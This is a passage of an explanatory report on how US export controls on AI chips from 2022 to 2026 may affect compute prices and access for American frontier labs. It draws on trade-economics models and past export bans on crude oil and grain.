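# Export controls on AI chips: their effect on compute prices and access for US frontier labs

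## The controls, the chip market and the claim under test

US export controls on AI chips ban, or require a licence for, sales of the most advanced American AI processors to certain countries, chiefly China. The first controls took effect in October 2022, and the government has revised them almost every year since. They are meant to deny rival states the computing power, or compute, that companies and armies need to train and run advanced AI models. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip to a Chinese company, it may sell it to an American one, so the controls might also let American AI companies pay less for compute or wait less time for it. Whether this happens, and for which companies, depends on how the chip market works and on exactly what the controls forbid.

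### From chip design to rented hours

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI because its core computations reduce to multiplying matrices, and a GPU performs many small multiplications at once while an ordinary processor performs few. Since 2017, Nvidia has added circuits only for matrix arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

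These chips improve quickly whatever governments do. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices took about five years to double. At those rates, computing speed per dollar of release price doubles about every two years. Any effect of export controls on the cost of compute comes on top of that trend and is easy to confuse with it.

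Nvidia designs most AI accelerators. AMD is its main rival, with Intel some way behind, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips. AMD's best chip of 2025 was slightly faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the gain too small to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia has better software. Nvidia owns no factories for these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step joins the two. A shortage at any of these stages limits how many accelerators reach the market. Blocking an export may therefore free a finished chip for other buyers, or only a place in TSMC's production schedule or a batch of memory.

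The biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They keep some accelerators for their own products and rent out the rest. Smaller cloud companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out accelerators. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are mostly renters. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute under long contracts, while Google trains on machines it owns. Universities, start-ups and nonprofits rent by the hour, apply for time on public clusters, or buy a few machines.

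Buying a chip and renting one are different transactions with different prices. A buyer pays for the chip once, then pays for electricity and housing and bears the risk that a better chip makes it obsolete. A renter pays a rental rate, the price of one accelerator for one hour, either on demand or under a contract of months or years. If an accelerator and its share of the building cost $40,000 and bring in $2 an hour after running costs, the owner needs 20,000 hours of full use, more than two years, to recover the money. The rental rate in a given month depends on how many accelerators are already in data centres and how many customers want them, whereas the chip price is what Nvidia charges for the next batch. Nvidia may also charge less than the most eager buyers would pay and let orders queue, which economists call rationing. A change in supply can therefore affect the chip price, the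 rental rate or the length of the queue, or none of them for a while.

Buyers barred by the controls have had another reason to rent. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, note that owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable than renting it, but describe cloud access as the easiest way around a ban on shipments. Export law allowed such access for years. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore legally rent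 one in Malaysia.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the export rules, and it issued the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. They covered any chip that met two conditions at once: a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance (TPP) is the regulators' measure of speed:

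TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

Here MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a factor of two because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the threshold. The newer H100 scores about 15,800.

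Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these used essentially the same silicon with a slower connection between chips. They were legal to sell in China because the controls applied only to chips that met both conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, ended that. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law firm's summary, the bureau acted to close loopholes, and the chip rule took effect on 17 November. The new test dropped the connection speed. A chip now falls into the strictest category if its TPP reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and it has enough performance per square millimetre. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under these limits. By 2025 the best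 accelerator on sale in the United States, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's TPP.

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued several more rules, which Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) surveys. Controls adopted in 2024 extended to high-bandwidth memory. On 15 January 2025 the bureau published the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and it added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. Most exporters had until 15 May to comply, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that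 it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the same administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

The controls loosened further on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The rule putting this into effect came on 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes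 per second, provided that the exporter certifies, among other things, that American customers will not face shortages. The presumption of refusal still applies to stronger chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to which the B300 belongs. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change cut the gap between the best chip on sale in America and the best one legally exportable to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

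Far fewer H200s reached China than the rule allowed. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason. American rules are only one limit on Chinese purchases, and much of the resistance came from the Chinese side. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports.

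The current regime dates from 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect, meaning that it binds at once while the public still has time to comment (in this case until 19 January 2027). Its main purpose is to close the rental route. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, Russia and Iran. The location of the data centre does not matter, and nor does that of the subsidiary doing the renting. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in such documents.)

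According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, either at one site or across sites linked to work as one. That is about 760 H200s or 215 B300s, which is tiny compared with the clusters frontier labs train on. The licence requirement also applies when a data centre that already has its chips starts serving such customers. Operators who were already serving them before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence, and officials will decide applications case by case. Online retailers and social media companies may continue to rent compute for their recommendation systems, which the bureau does not regard as the same kind of threat.

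Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also face their own licence requirement because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made at foreign factories, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule.

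The new licence may leave a gap, because it applies to the export or transfer of a chip and not to the rental itself, and the bureau's summary refers to overseas data centres. Tang and Tran had noted in February that remote use of hardware inside the United States raises harder legal questions. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would explicitly extend export-control authority to cloud services. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) lists further proposals in the Senate, including one that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

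### A security policy with a possible side effect

None of these measures was designed to make compute cheaper in America. The bureau justifies them on national security grounds, and the November 2026 rule cites the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The criteria for success are less settled. Tang and Tran complain that Washington has never decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth, or only influence the conditions in which it develops.

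The rules did not cover domestic supply until January 2026, when the bureau made it a condition for selling the H200. Even then, the bureau's concern was security. It wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States, and that exports would not use up factory capacity in a way that harmed American security. Still, the condition makes sense only if the bureau believed that Chinese and American customers might be drawing on the same limited production.

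That belief is the starting point of the claim under test, which is that a chip not sold abroad becomes a cheaper chip at home. Put fully, the claim has five premises:

1. The controls remove foreign demand. Barred buyers must end up with less American compute than they would otherwise have had, after allowing for smuggling and rental abroad, and for purchases that Beijing would have blocked anyway.
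2. The freed production reaches domestic buyers. Nvidia and its suppliers could instead make fewer chips, or sell them in Europe or the Gulf.
3. The price or the queue then falls. Extra chips have to be numerous enough to matter in a market where demand is growing fast, and Nvidia has to pass some of the benefit on.
4. The benefit spreads beyond the largest buyers. If hyperscalers and the best-funded labs take all the additional chips, everyone else may notice nothing.
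5. Safety research shares in it. This means compute for testing, understanding and aligning AI models, whether inside the labs or at universities, public institutes and nonprofits.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so a partial failure early on reduces every later effect. For instance, if buyers barred from American chips still meet half of their demand with them, at most half of the potential benefit remains for anyone at home. The following sections take the premises in order, starting with how export restrictions can change domestic prices.

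## How an export restriction can move the domestic price

An export restriction takes some buyers out of a market. Whether the remaining buyers pay less depends on how sellers set their prices and whether factories are already running at their limit. Most of the theory comes from work on farm goods and minerals. The usual result, as given by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, is that the restriction lowers the price at home, which helps buyers there and hurts producers. If the country exports enough to affect the world price, the restriction also raises the price abroad, which hurts buyers there and helps rival producers.

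That result assumes many competing sellers. Nvidia sells most AI accelerators, can charge different customers different prices, and may let orders queue instead of raising its price, and each of these differences changes the effect on the domestic price.

### Many competing sellers

In a competitive market the price settles where the quantity that buyers want equals the quantity that producers offer. Two elasticities describe how the market reacts to a shock. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. The elasticity of supply, n, is the percentage by which producers raise output. McAfee (2006), in *Introduction to Economic Analysis*, a textbook, writes demand as a × p^(−e) and supply as b × p^n, where p is the price and a and b measure the size of the two sides. Setting them equal gives the price:

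p = (a/b)^(1/(e + n))

Suppose barred buyers took a share s of output, and that they reacted to prices much as other buyers did. A control that shuts them out shrinks a to a × (1 − s) and leaves b alone. So:

new price = old price × (1 − s)^(1/(e + n))

When a tenth of demand disappears, sellers have chips left over. The price falls until domestic buyers take more or producers make less, and if neither group responds much to price, it has to fall a long way. The table shows the fall in the domestic price for several values of s.

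| Share of output barred buyers took | e + n = 0.5 | e + n = 1 | e + n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 36% | 20% | 11% |

By the same algebra, the share of the freed chips that reaches home buyers is close to e/(e + n). They get all of the freed chips when producers cannot adjust output, and very few when producers adjust it easily. Suppose an industry makes 100 chips, the government bars the buyers of 10 of them, and e and n are both 0.5. The price falls by 10 percent, output drops to about 95, and home buyers end up with about 95 chips instead of 90. They get roughly half of the freed chips, and producers do not make the rest.

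Leakage reduces the effect. If a share L of the barred demand is still met through smuggling, subsidiaries or overseas rental, s(1 − L) replaces s in the formula. For example, if s is 10 percent, L is 50 percent and e + n is 1, the price falls by 5 percent instead of 10. Legal rental counts as leakage too, because it uses chips from the same production.

Home demand also grows. If it grows by a fraction g while supply conditions stay the same, (1 − s)(1 + g) replaces (1 − s). With s = 10 percent, g = 30 percent and e + n = 1, the result is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so the price rises by 17 percent. If foreign demand had grown at the same pace, the price without the control would have risen by 30 percent, so the control still makes chips 10 percent cheaper than they would have been. Whether the price rises or falls is therefore no evidence of whether the control had an effect. Growth in demand and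 supply cancels when one compares prices with and without the control. The relevant value of s is the share barred buyers would be taking now, which may be far from their share in 2022.

Demand has grown much faster than 30 percent. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Revenue depends on both price and quantity, but if the price elasticity of demand (e) is 1, buyers spend the same total at any price, so spending grows at the same rate as demand. An effect of 5 or 10 percent from the export restriction is hard to detect when spending has more than doubled.

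Nobody seems to have measured e or n directly for AI accelerators. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, found no estimate for matrix multiplication, so they collected estimates for rented cloud machines. Of two recent studies, one put e at 0.63 to 0.94 for most groups of machines, and the other put it at about 0.5. In an older study, *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated 1.2 for public cloud in 2013 and found that demand for servers bought outright hardly responded to price. Demand for compute also depends on demand for what labs make with it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, give a preliminary estimate of just above one for the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models.

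If factories are full and n is close to zero, a 10 percent Chinese share implies a price fall of 11 to 19 percent for e between 0.5 and 0.94. If n is 1, the fall is 5 to 7 percent. The 10 percent is a convenient number for illustration, not an estimate of the actual share. The cloud studies also cover ordinary virtual machines, and a frontier lab in a training race may care less about price than the average cloud customer.

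*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) studied a natural experiment in the opposite direction, the arrival of miners of a cryptocurrency called Pearl on Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs. The share of cheap graphics cards in use rose from about 57 to 94 percent, and their median rental price rose by 38 percent. The price of data-centre GPUs, which the miners mostly did not use, rose by 15 percent over the same period, so the study attributes the other 23 points to mining. If miners account for the whole rise in use, they would be renting 37 of the 94 percent, or 39 percent of the cards in use. e + n has to be about 2.4 for their departure to undo a 23 percent price rise.

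That is near the end of the range where controls have little effect. But more than 40 percent of those cards were idle before the miners came, so owners could easily offer more hours. A fully booked market would have a smaller n and a larger price response. The method also assumes that prices for cheap cards and data-centre GPUs would otherwise have followed the same trend. Prices were stable for the six months beforehand, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

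The price fall shrinks over time, as producers respond to the lower price by investing less and n grows. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of Export Bans* (2023) describes this pattern for India's ban on rice exports, where the price drops sharply, then partly recovers as farmers plant less, but stays below its free-trade level. For chips, the equivalent of planting less is ordering less factory space and memory. If e is 0.5 and n rises from 0 to 1.5 over several years, a 19 percent fall in price shrinks to 5 percent.

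Chips, unlike rice, also cost a great deal to design before the first one sells. A smaller world market lowers the return on that work and might slow the improvement that makes compute cheaper, though it is hard to say how much this matters. Nvidia is unlikely to run short of cash for now. It earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Weaker incentives are a more plausible problem, but demand elsewhere is growing so quickly that losing one country may not change them much.

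### A dominant seller with a price for each market

Many export industries are not competitive. The OECD's *Economics of Export Restrictions as Applied to Industrial Raw Materials* models mining as a few large firms, each taking the others' output into account when choosing its own. The AI chip market is even more concentrated, with Nvidia dominant, so the simplest useful model has one seller that sets a separate price for each market, which economists call third-degree price discrimination.

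Let c be the cost of making one more chip, and suppose it does not change with output. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the profit-maximising margin in each market:

(p − c)/p = 1/e, which rearranges to p = c × e/(e − 1)

Here e is the elasticity of demand for this seller's product in that market alone, and it must be above 1. If it were below 1, the seller could earn more revenue from fewer chips by raising its price, so it would keep raising it until buyers became more sensitive to price.

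The formula for the home price does not include the foreign market, so the home price stays the same if the government closes that market. The seller was already charging the most profitable home price and had no reason to hold back chips it could have sold profitably at home, so when exports stop, it makes fewer chips.

An export ban can leave the domestic price unchanged when the seller already charges home and foreign buyers different prices. In an example from Columbia Business School's teaching handout *Examples on Monopoly and Third Degree Price Discrimination*, one group of customers buys 100 − p units at price p, another buys 120 − 0.5p, and each unit costs $20 to make. The seller charges the second group $130 and the first $60, which matches the first group's elasticity of 1.5 at that price (20 × 1.5/0.5 = 60). If the first group is home buyers and the second is foreign buyers, a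 ban on exports leaves the home price at $60 and home purchases at 40 units, while total output drops from 95 to 40.

Full factories change this. The University of Oxford's *Notes on 3rd Degree Price Discrimination* give the general condition: the last unit sold must add the same revenue in every market, and that revenue must equal the marginal cost of total output. When a factory can make no more, selling a unit at home means giving up a sale abroad, and the profit forgone becomes part of the cost of serving home buyers. Writing k for this value of scarce capacity:

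p = (c + k) × e/(e − 1)

According to other MIT OpenCourseWare notes, electricity companies and cinemas charge more at busy times for the same reason. An export ban removes the customers for whom the seller was reserving capacity, which can lower k and, with it, the home price.

Suppose the seller in the Columbia example can make only 65 units. It maximizes profit by selling 20 at home for $80 each and 45 abroad for $150 each. An extra unit of capacity would bring in $60 of revenue and cost $20 to use, so k is $40. After an export ban, k is zero and the home price falls to $60. The handout also has a case in which each unit costs more to make than the one before. Its printed solution contains an arithmetic error. The corrected home price is $94 with both markets open and $75 with the foreign market closed.

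| Production | Home price, before and after the ban | Home sales | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost, no limit | $60 → $60 | 40 → 40 | 95 → 40 |
| Constant cost, at most 65 units | $80 → $60 | 20 → 40 | 65 → 40 |
| Cost rising with output | $94 → $75 | 6 → 25 | 44 → 25 |

The price drops are large because foreign buyers take most of the output in this example. Even so, where output was capped at 65, home buyers received only 20 of the 45 freed units.

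In a market growing this fast, home demand may absorb all the freed capacity and keep the factories full. If home and foreign buyers are also equally sensitive to price, the seller charges both the price at which it sells everything it can make. The home price then falls to (1 − s)^(1/e) times its earlier level, which is the competitive formula with n = 0. So a dominant seller behaves differently from a competitive industry only when it has spare capacity.

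Nvidia's gross margin gives a rough value for e. Xinhua reports a margin of 74.8 percent, which makes the price about four times the production cost. If that margin equals 1/e, then e is about 1.34, and a restriction that bars a tenth of demand lowers the price by just under 8 percent. This estimate is crude because gross margin is an average over everything Nvidia sells, and part of it may be k, in which case e is higher and the price falls less.

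An e of 1.34 also seems to conflict with the estimates below 1 for cloud machines, but the two may measure different things. Demand for one company's chips responds more to price than demand for compute as a whole, because a lab that finds Nvidia's chips too expensive can switch to AMD's or Google's. Alternatively, Nvidia may be charging less than it could.

All this assumes that customers cannot resell to each other. If they can, the seller may have to charge roughly one price everywhere, somewhere between the two it would prefer. Closing a foreign market would then lower the home price if the buyers there were less sensitive to price than home buyers, and raise it if they were more sensitive, so theory alone does not determine the direction.

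### A seller that lets buyers queue

A seller may keep its list price low and ration its chips to retain long-standing customers, avoid a political row over profiteering, or discourage buyers from designing their own.

Suppose the list price is $30,000, the industry can make 100 chips, and buyers want 130 at that price. If e is 1, the market-clearing price is $39,000. An export restriction then bars buyers who wanted 13 of the 130 chips, so orders fall to 117 and unmet demand drops from 30 chips to 17. The market-clearing price falls by 10 percent to $35,100, which matches the competitive formula with n = 0, but the list price stays at $30,000. It would come under pressure to fall only if the barred buyers had accounted for more than 23 percent of demand.

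The change shows up in resale prices and rental rates, because resellers and many cloud companies charge as much as buyers will pay. Before the ban, a chip that a cloud company bought at list price was worth $9,000 more than the company paid. After the ban, the difference is $5,100. Companies at the front of the queue therefore lose part of their windfall, renters pay less, and some buyers further back get chips they would otherwise have waited for. A hyperscaler that uses its chips for its own products and was already getting all it ordered gains nothing directly.

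Rental rates respond slowly because a control on shipments does not change the number of accelerators already installed. According to a rule in McAfee, a small percentage increase in supply lowers the price by about that percentage divided by e + n, where e is the elasticity of demand and n is the elasticity of supply. When the installed machines are fully booked, n is about zero. Suppose diverted chips add 5 percent to that stock in their first year. Rental rates would then end up about 10 percent lower than they would have been if e is 0.5, or about 5 percent lower if e is 0.94. Nvidia's list prices would not show this difference.

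### Ban, quota and export tax

Governments can restrict exports without banning them. An export tax charges a fee on each unit exported, and a quota caps the number of units. Both create a price gap between the restricted market and the home market, which becomes income for whoever collects it.

Suppose foreign buyers will pay 60 − q for the last chip they import, where q is the number exported, in thousands, and prices are in thousands of dollars. The home price is 20 + q, which rises with exports because foreign and home buyers compete for the same chips. Under free trade, the country exports 20,000 chips and all buyers pay $40,000 per chip. The last column of the table shows the combined gain or loss to the exporting country's buyers, producers and treasury.

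| Policy | Exports | Home price | Foreign price | Who collects the gap | Gain over free trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $10,000 a chip | 15,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 | The government, $150 million | +$62.5 million |
| Quota of 15,000 chips | 15,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 | Licence holders, $150 million | +$62.5 million if they are at home, −$87.5 million if they are abroad |
| Ban | 0 | $20,000 | $60,000 | Nobody legally, smugglers on any leaked chips | −$200 million |

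An export tax and a quota that allows the same volume of exports have the same effect on the domestic price. Under a tax, the treasury collects the difference between the foreign and domestic prices. Under a quota, the treasury collects it if the government auctions export licences, and exporters keep it if the government gives them away. A ban gives home buyers the lowest price of the three, so an American lab that cared only about its compute bill would prefer it. But a ban costs the country the most, because producers lose more than buyers gain and no revenue offsets the loss.

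The US presumption of denial for Blackwell chips works as a ban. The 25 percent fee on H200 sales to China works like an export tax, and would come to about $600 million on the $2.4 billion sold in the October quarter. In the model with constant costs, the fee raises the price in China and doesn't change the American price. It can lower the American price only when factories are full, by making sales to China less attractive and so reducing k.

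If the aim were to lower prices at home, a government could do so while giving up less trade. *Modifying Export Taxes and Quotas To Make Them Less Market-Distorting* (Liefert, Westcott and Wainio, 2013) proposes changes to farm export taxes and quotas that would allow more exports while keeping the policies' effects on the home price, home purchases and revenue. A ban cannot be adjusted in this way.

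The gain from the tax in the table illustrates the terms-of-trade argument. A country's terms of trade are the prices it gets for its exports relative to the prices it pays for imports. A large exporter can push up the world price by selling a little less, and so earn more on what it still sells. A textbook from Macmillan compares this with the better-known import tariff, which can also benefit a large country if it is not too high. *International Trade Theory and Policy* (2004) explains that the exporter's gain on prices is the importer's loss, and that the world is worse off overall because production and consumption both move away from their most efficient levels. In the example, the importing country loses $87.5 million, and the net loss to the world is $25 million.

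This argument does not support a total ban, because the benefit comes from a better price on the goods a country still exports. In the example, the best tax is about $13,300 a chip, which adds $66.7 million. Any higher tax reduces that gain, and at $40,000 exports stop and the country loses the whole $200 million gain from trade. The case for a ban has to rest on security, which the model leaves out.

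An export restriction raises the price that producers in the importing country can charge, so they expand or new ones enter, as the textbook chapter *Export Taxes* notes. If an American ban helps Chinese chip designers grow, Chinese demand for American chips shrinks over time, which lowers s and any discount the ban gave US buyers.

For AI chips, the case for even a moderate tax is weaker than the example suggests. The example assumes that competition among exporters drives the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, so only the government can make foreign buyers pay more. Nvidia already charges about four times what its chips cost to make, so its margin probably includes most of what a tax could extract from foreign buyers.

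## What earlier export bans did to prices at home

Governments have restricted exports of oil, grain and minerals many times, usually to keep them cheap or plentiful at home. The effect on domestic prices was often smaller than they hoped. In the case that most resembles the market for compute, refineries bought crude oil at a large discount, but wholesale fuel prices did not fall.

### The American ban on crude oil exports

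In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress banned the export of most crude oil produced in the United States. The main exception was oil for use in Canada. For more than thirty years the ban had little effect on prices, because domestic production was mostly falling and American refineries relied on imports. They could buy either domestic or foreign oil, so the two cost about the same.

Then new drilling techniques opened up oil in shale rock, and US production rose from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to 9.4 million in 2015. West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the American benchmark priced at Cushing, Oklahoma, had long tracked Brent, the North Sea benchmark for world prices. In 2011, WTI fell as much as $31 a barrel below international prices, in 2019 dollars. Congress repealed the ban on crude oil exports in December 2015.

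The Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Crude Oil Markets* (2020) compared Brent, the international benchmark, with the price that producers received in the five largest oil states, month by month from 2009 to early 2020. It searched the whole period for dates when the average gap jumped, without assuming that anything changed when the crude export ban was repealed. Within five months of the repeal, crude prices rose relative to Brent by 4.1 percent in Colorado, 4.6 percent in Texas, 4.9 percent in Oklahoma and 8.4 percent in North Dakota. New Mexico had no significant change. At $50 a barrel, the increases are about $2 to $4. Earlier studies, collected in GAO's *Changing Crude Oil Markets* (2014), had predicted $2 to $8.

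The method includes no other explanatory variables, and GAO acknowledges that new pipelines or other changes may have coincided with the repeal. The increases also faded after little more than a year in Texas, Oklahoma and Colorado and almost three years in North Dakota, partly because production in some regions had again outgrown the pipelines.

Pipelines also explain most of the much larger gap of 2011. Agerton and Upton, in *Decomposing Crude Price Differentials*, reasoned that if the ban had been the main cause, oil on the Gulf Coast would have lost value too, since producers could otherwise have exported it from nearby ports. But between January 2007 and April 2012, a Louisiana crude similar to WTI lost only $0.59 a year relative to Brent, while WTI lost about $3.50. In May 2012 the owners of the Seaway pipeline reversed its flow to carry oil from Cushing to the coast. WTI then regained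 about $5 a year, with the ban still in force.

Agerton and Upton also related the price gaps to two possible bottlenecks. The first was pipeline capacity, measured by the share of oil that left the middle of the country by rail or barge, which cost more than pipelines. The second was the Gulf Coast refineries' capacity for light shale oil, since many were equipped for heavy crude. This was measured by the density of the oil they processed. Scarce pipeline capacity explained half to three quarters of the discount. At its worst, the pipeline shortage accounted for $13 to $23 a barrel, while the refinery mismatch accounted for less than $3. The measure of refinery limits is coarse, however, and Agerton and Upton do not conclude that the ban had no effect.

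The crude oil export ban probably had some effect on prices near the end. *How Oil-Price Shocks Affect Producers and Consumers* (Kellogg, 2014) attributes the gap that remained after new pipelines opened to the ban and to refineries' preference for heavy oil. *Resource Booms and the Macroeconomy* (Çakır Melek, Plante and Yücel, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of trade in several types of crude between the United States and the rest of the world. In the model, the ban starts to matter once shale oil has displaced most imports of light crude, and it matters most in 2014 and 2015. It would not bind at all if American refineries could use more light oil. The ban therefore seems to have lowered domestic crude prices by several percent for a few years, and blaming it for the whole $31 gap would overstate its effect many times over.

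### Who kept the discount on Midwestern crude

Refineries stand between oil producers and motorists much as cloud companies stand between chipmakers and AI labs. The effect on the final buyer depends on pass-through, the share of a change in an input's price that reaches them. *The Incidence of an Oil Glut* (Borenstein and Kellogg, 2012) measured pass-through for the cheap crude at Cushing.

At times WTI cost over $20 a barrel less than Brent. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so a $20 discount passed on in full would have made fuel roughly 48 cents a gallon cheaper. Borenstein and Kellogg compared wholesale gasoline and diesel prices in the Midwest with those on the Gulf Coast, where refineries paid world prices for crude. Midwestern fuel prices did not fall in response to the crude glut.

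This happened because Midwestern refineries could not make enough fuel for their own region. Fuel companies brought in the rest from the Gulf Coast through fuel pipelines, which still had room although the crude pipelines were full. Midwestern buyers paid the Gulf Coast price plus transport for that fuel, so local refineries could charge the same for theirs. *The Incidence of an Oil Glut* (2012), a summary from the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, stresses that the refineries did not need market power to keep the discount on crude for themselves. They were already running at or near capacity, so a refinery that cut its fuel price would not have sold any more.

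Borenstein and Kellogg predicted that new pipelines would raise the price of Midwestern crude without raising the price of fuel. Several pipeline projects have since narrowed the gap between WTI and Brent, and Kellogg reports that fuel prices in the region did not rise with the price of crude.

Repealing the ban on crude oil exports had a similar effect across more of the country. In 2016 the gap between gasoline prices in New York and crude prices in Texas, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Colorado shrank by 9 to 17 percent. Some of that must have other causes, since crude in those states rose only about half as much against Brent. But GAO concludes that refiners' margins probably fell and that refiners could not charge drivers more, because the world market largely determines the price of gasoline. The ban had not covered fuel, so refiners could always sell it abroad. For compute, the equivalent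 of exporting gasoline is renting a foreign customer remote access to a chip, which export controls long allowed.

Cheaper inputs sometimes reach consumers. In *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017) used confidential records of what every American refiner paid for crude and charged for fuel between 2004 and 2015. The shale boom cut costs sharply for some refineries and hardly at all for others, often nearby, because of differences in pipelines and equipment. That variation let them estimate how fuel prices respond when one company's costs change and when its rivals' costs change too.

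| Whose costs change | Share that reaches fuel prices | Closest case for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One refiner | About 5% | Nvidia gives one cloud company a discount |
| All US refiners | About 22% | All American cloud companies pay less, but foreign ones do not |
| All refiners, including foreign ones | About 95% | Every cloud company pays less |

Competition pushes a product's price down when all the companies that make it get a cheaper input. If only one company gets it, that company has little reason to lower its price, because its rivals' costs have not changed.

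Rented compute could work the same way. Suppose customers want 100 accelerators. Cloud companies with good access to cheap chips can supply 60 of them and need $2.00 an hour to cover their costs, while other companies need $2.50. The rental rate is then $2.50, because customers also need the last 40 machines. If the favoured companies' costs fall to $1.80 because their chips become cheaper still, the rate stays at $2.50 and they keep another 20 cents an hour. The rate falls only if the favoured companies can expand enough to displace the others, or if the others' costs fall as well.

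The comparison fails when buyers get more chips rather than cheaper ones. Cheap crude produced no extra gasoline in the Midwest because the refineries were full. An extra accelerator adds to the hours available for rent once it is running in a data centre, so rental rates can fall even if no cloud company wants to cut its price. Borenstein and Kellogg's result would apply again if data centres ran short of electricity or space. Chips would then pile up and get cheaper, like crude at Cushing, while rented hours stayed expensive.

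Companies that profit from a bottleneck may try to prolong it. ConocoPhillips owned refineries in the Midwest and part of the Seaway pipeline. The economist McRae, whose work Agerton and Upton cite, argues that the company deliberately delayed reversing the pipeline's flow. By that account, the delay cost ConocoPhillips about $200,000 a day in pipeline profits but earned it about $2 million a day at its refineries. However, the company was selling many of its refineries at the time, which somewhat weakens McRae's argument.

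### Grain bans that did not hold, or that raised prices abroad

Several African governments have banned exports of maize, a staple food, when they feared shortages. Porteous (2017), in *Empirical effects of short-term export bans*, studied 13 such bans in five countries of East and Southern Africa. He used monthly prices from individual markets to measure the price gap between pairs of markets on either side of a border. This is a better test than the domestic price alone, because governments tend to impose bans when harvests are poor and prices would be high anyway.

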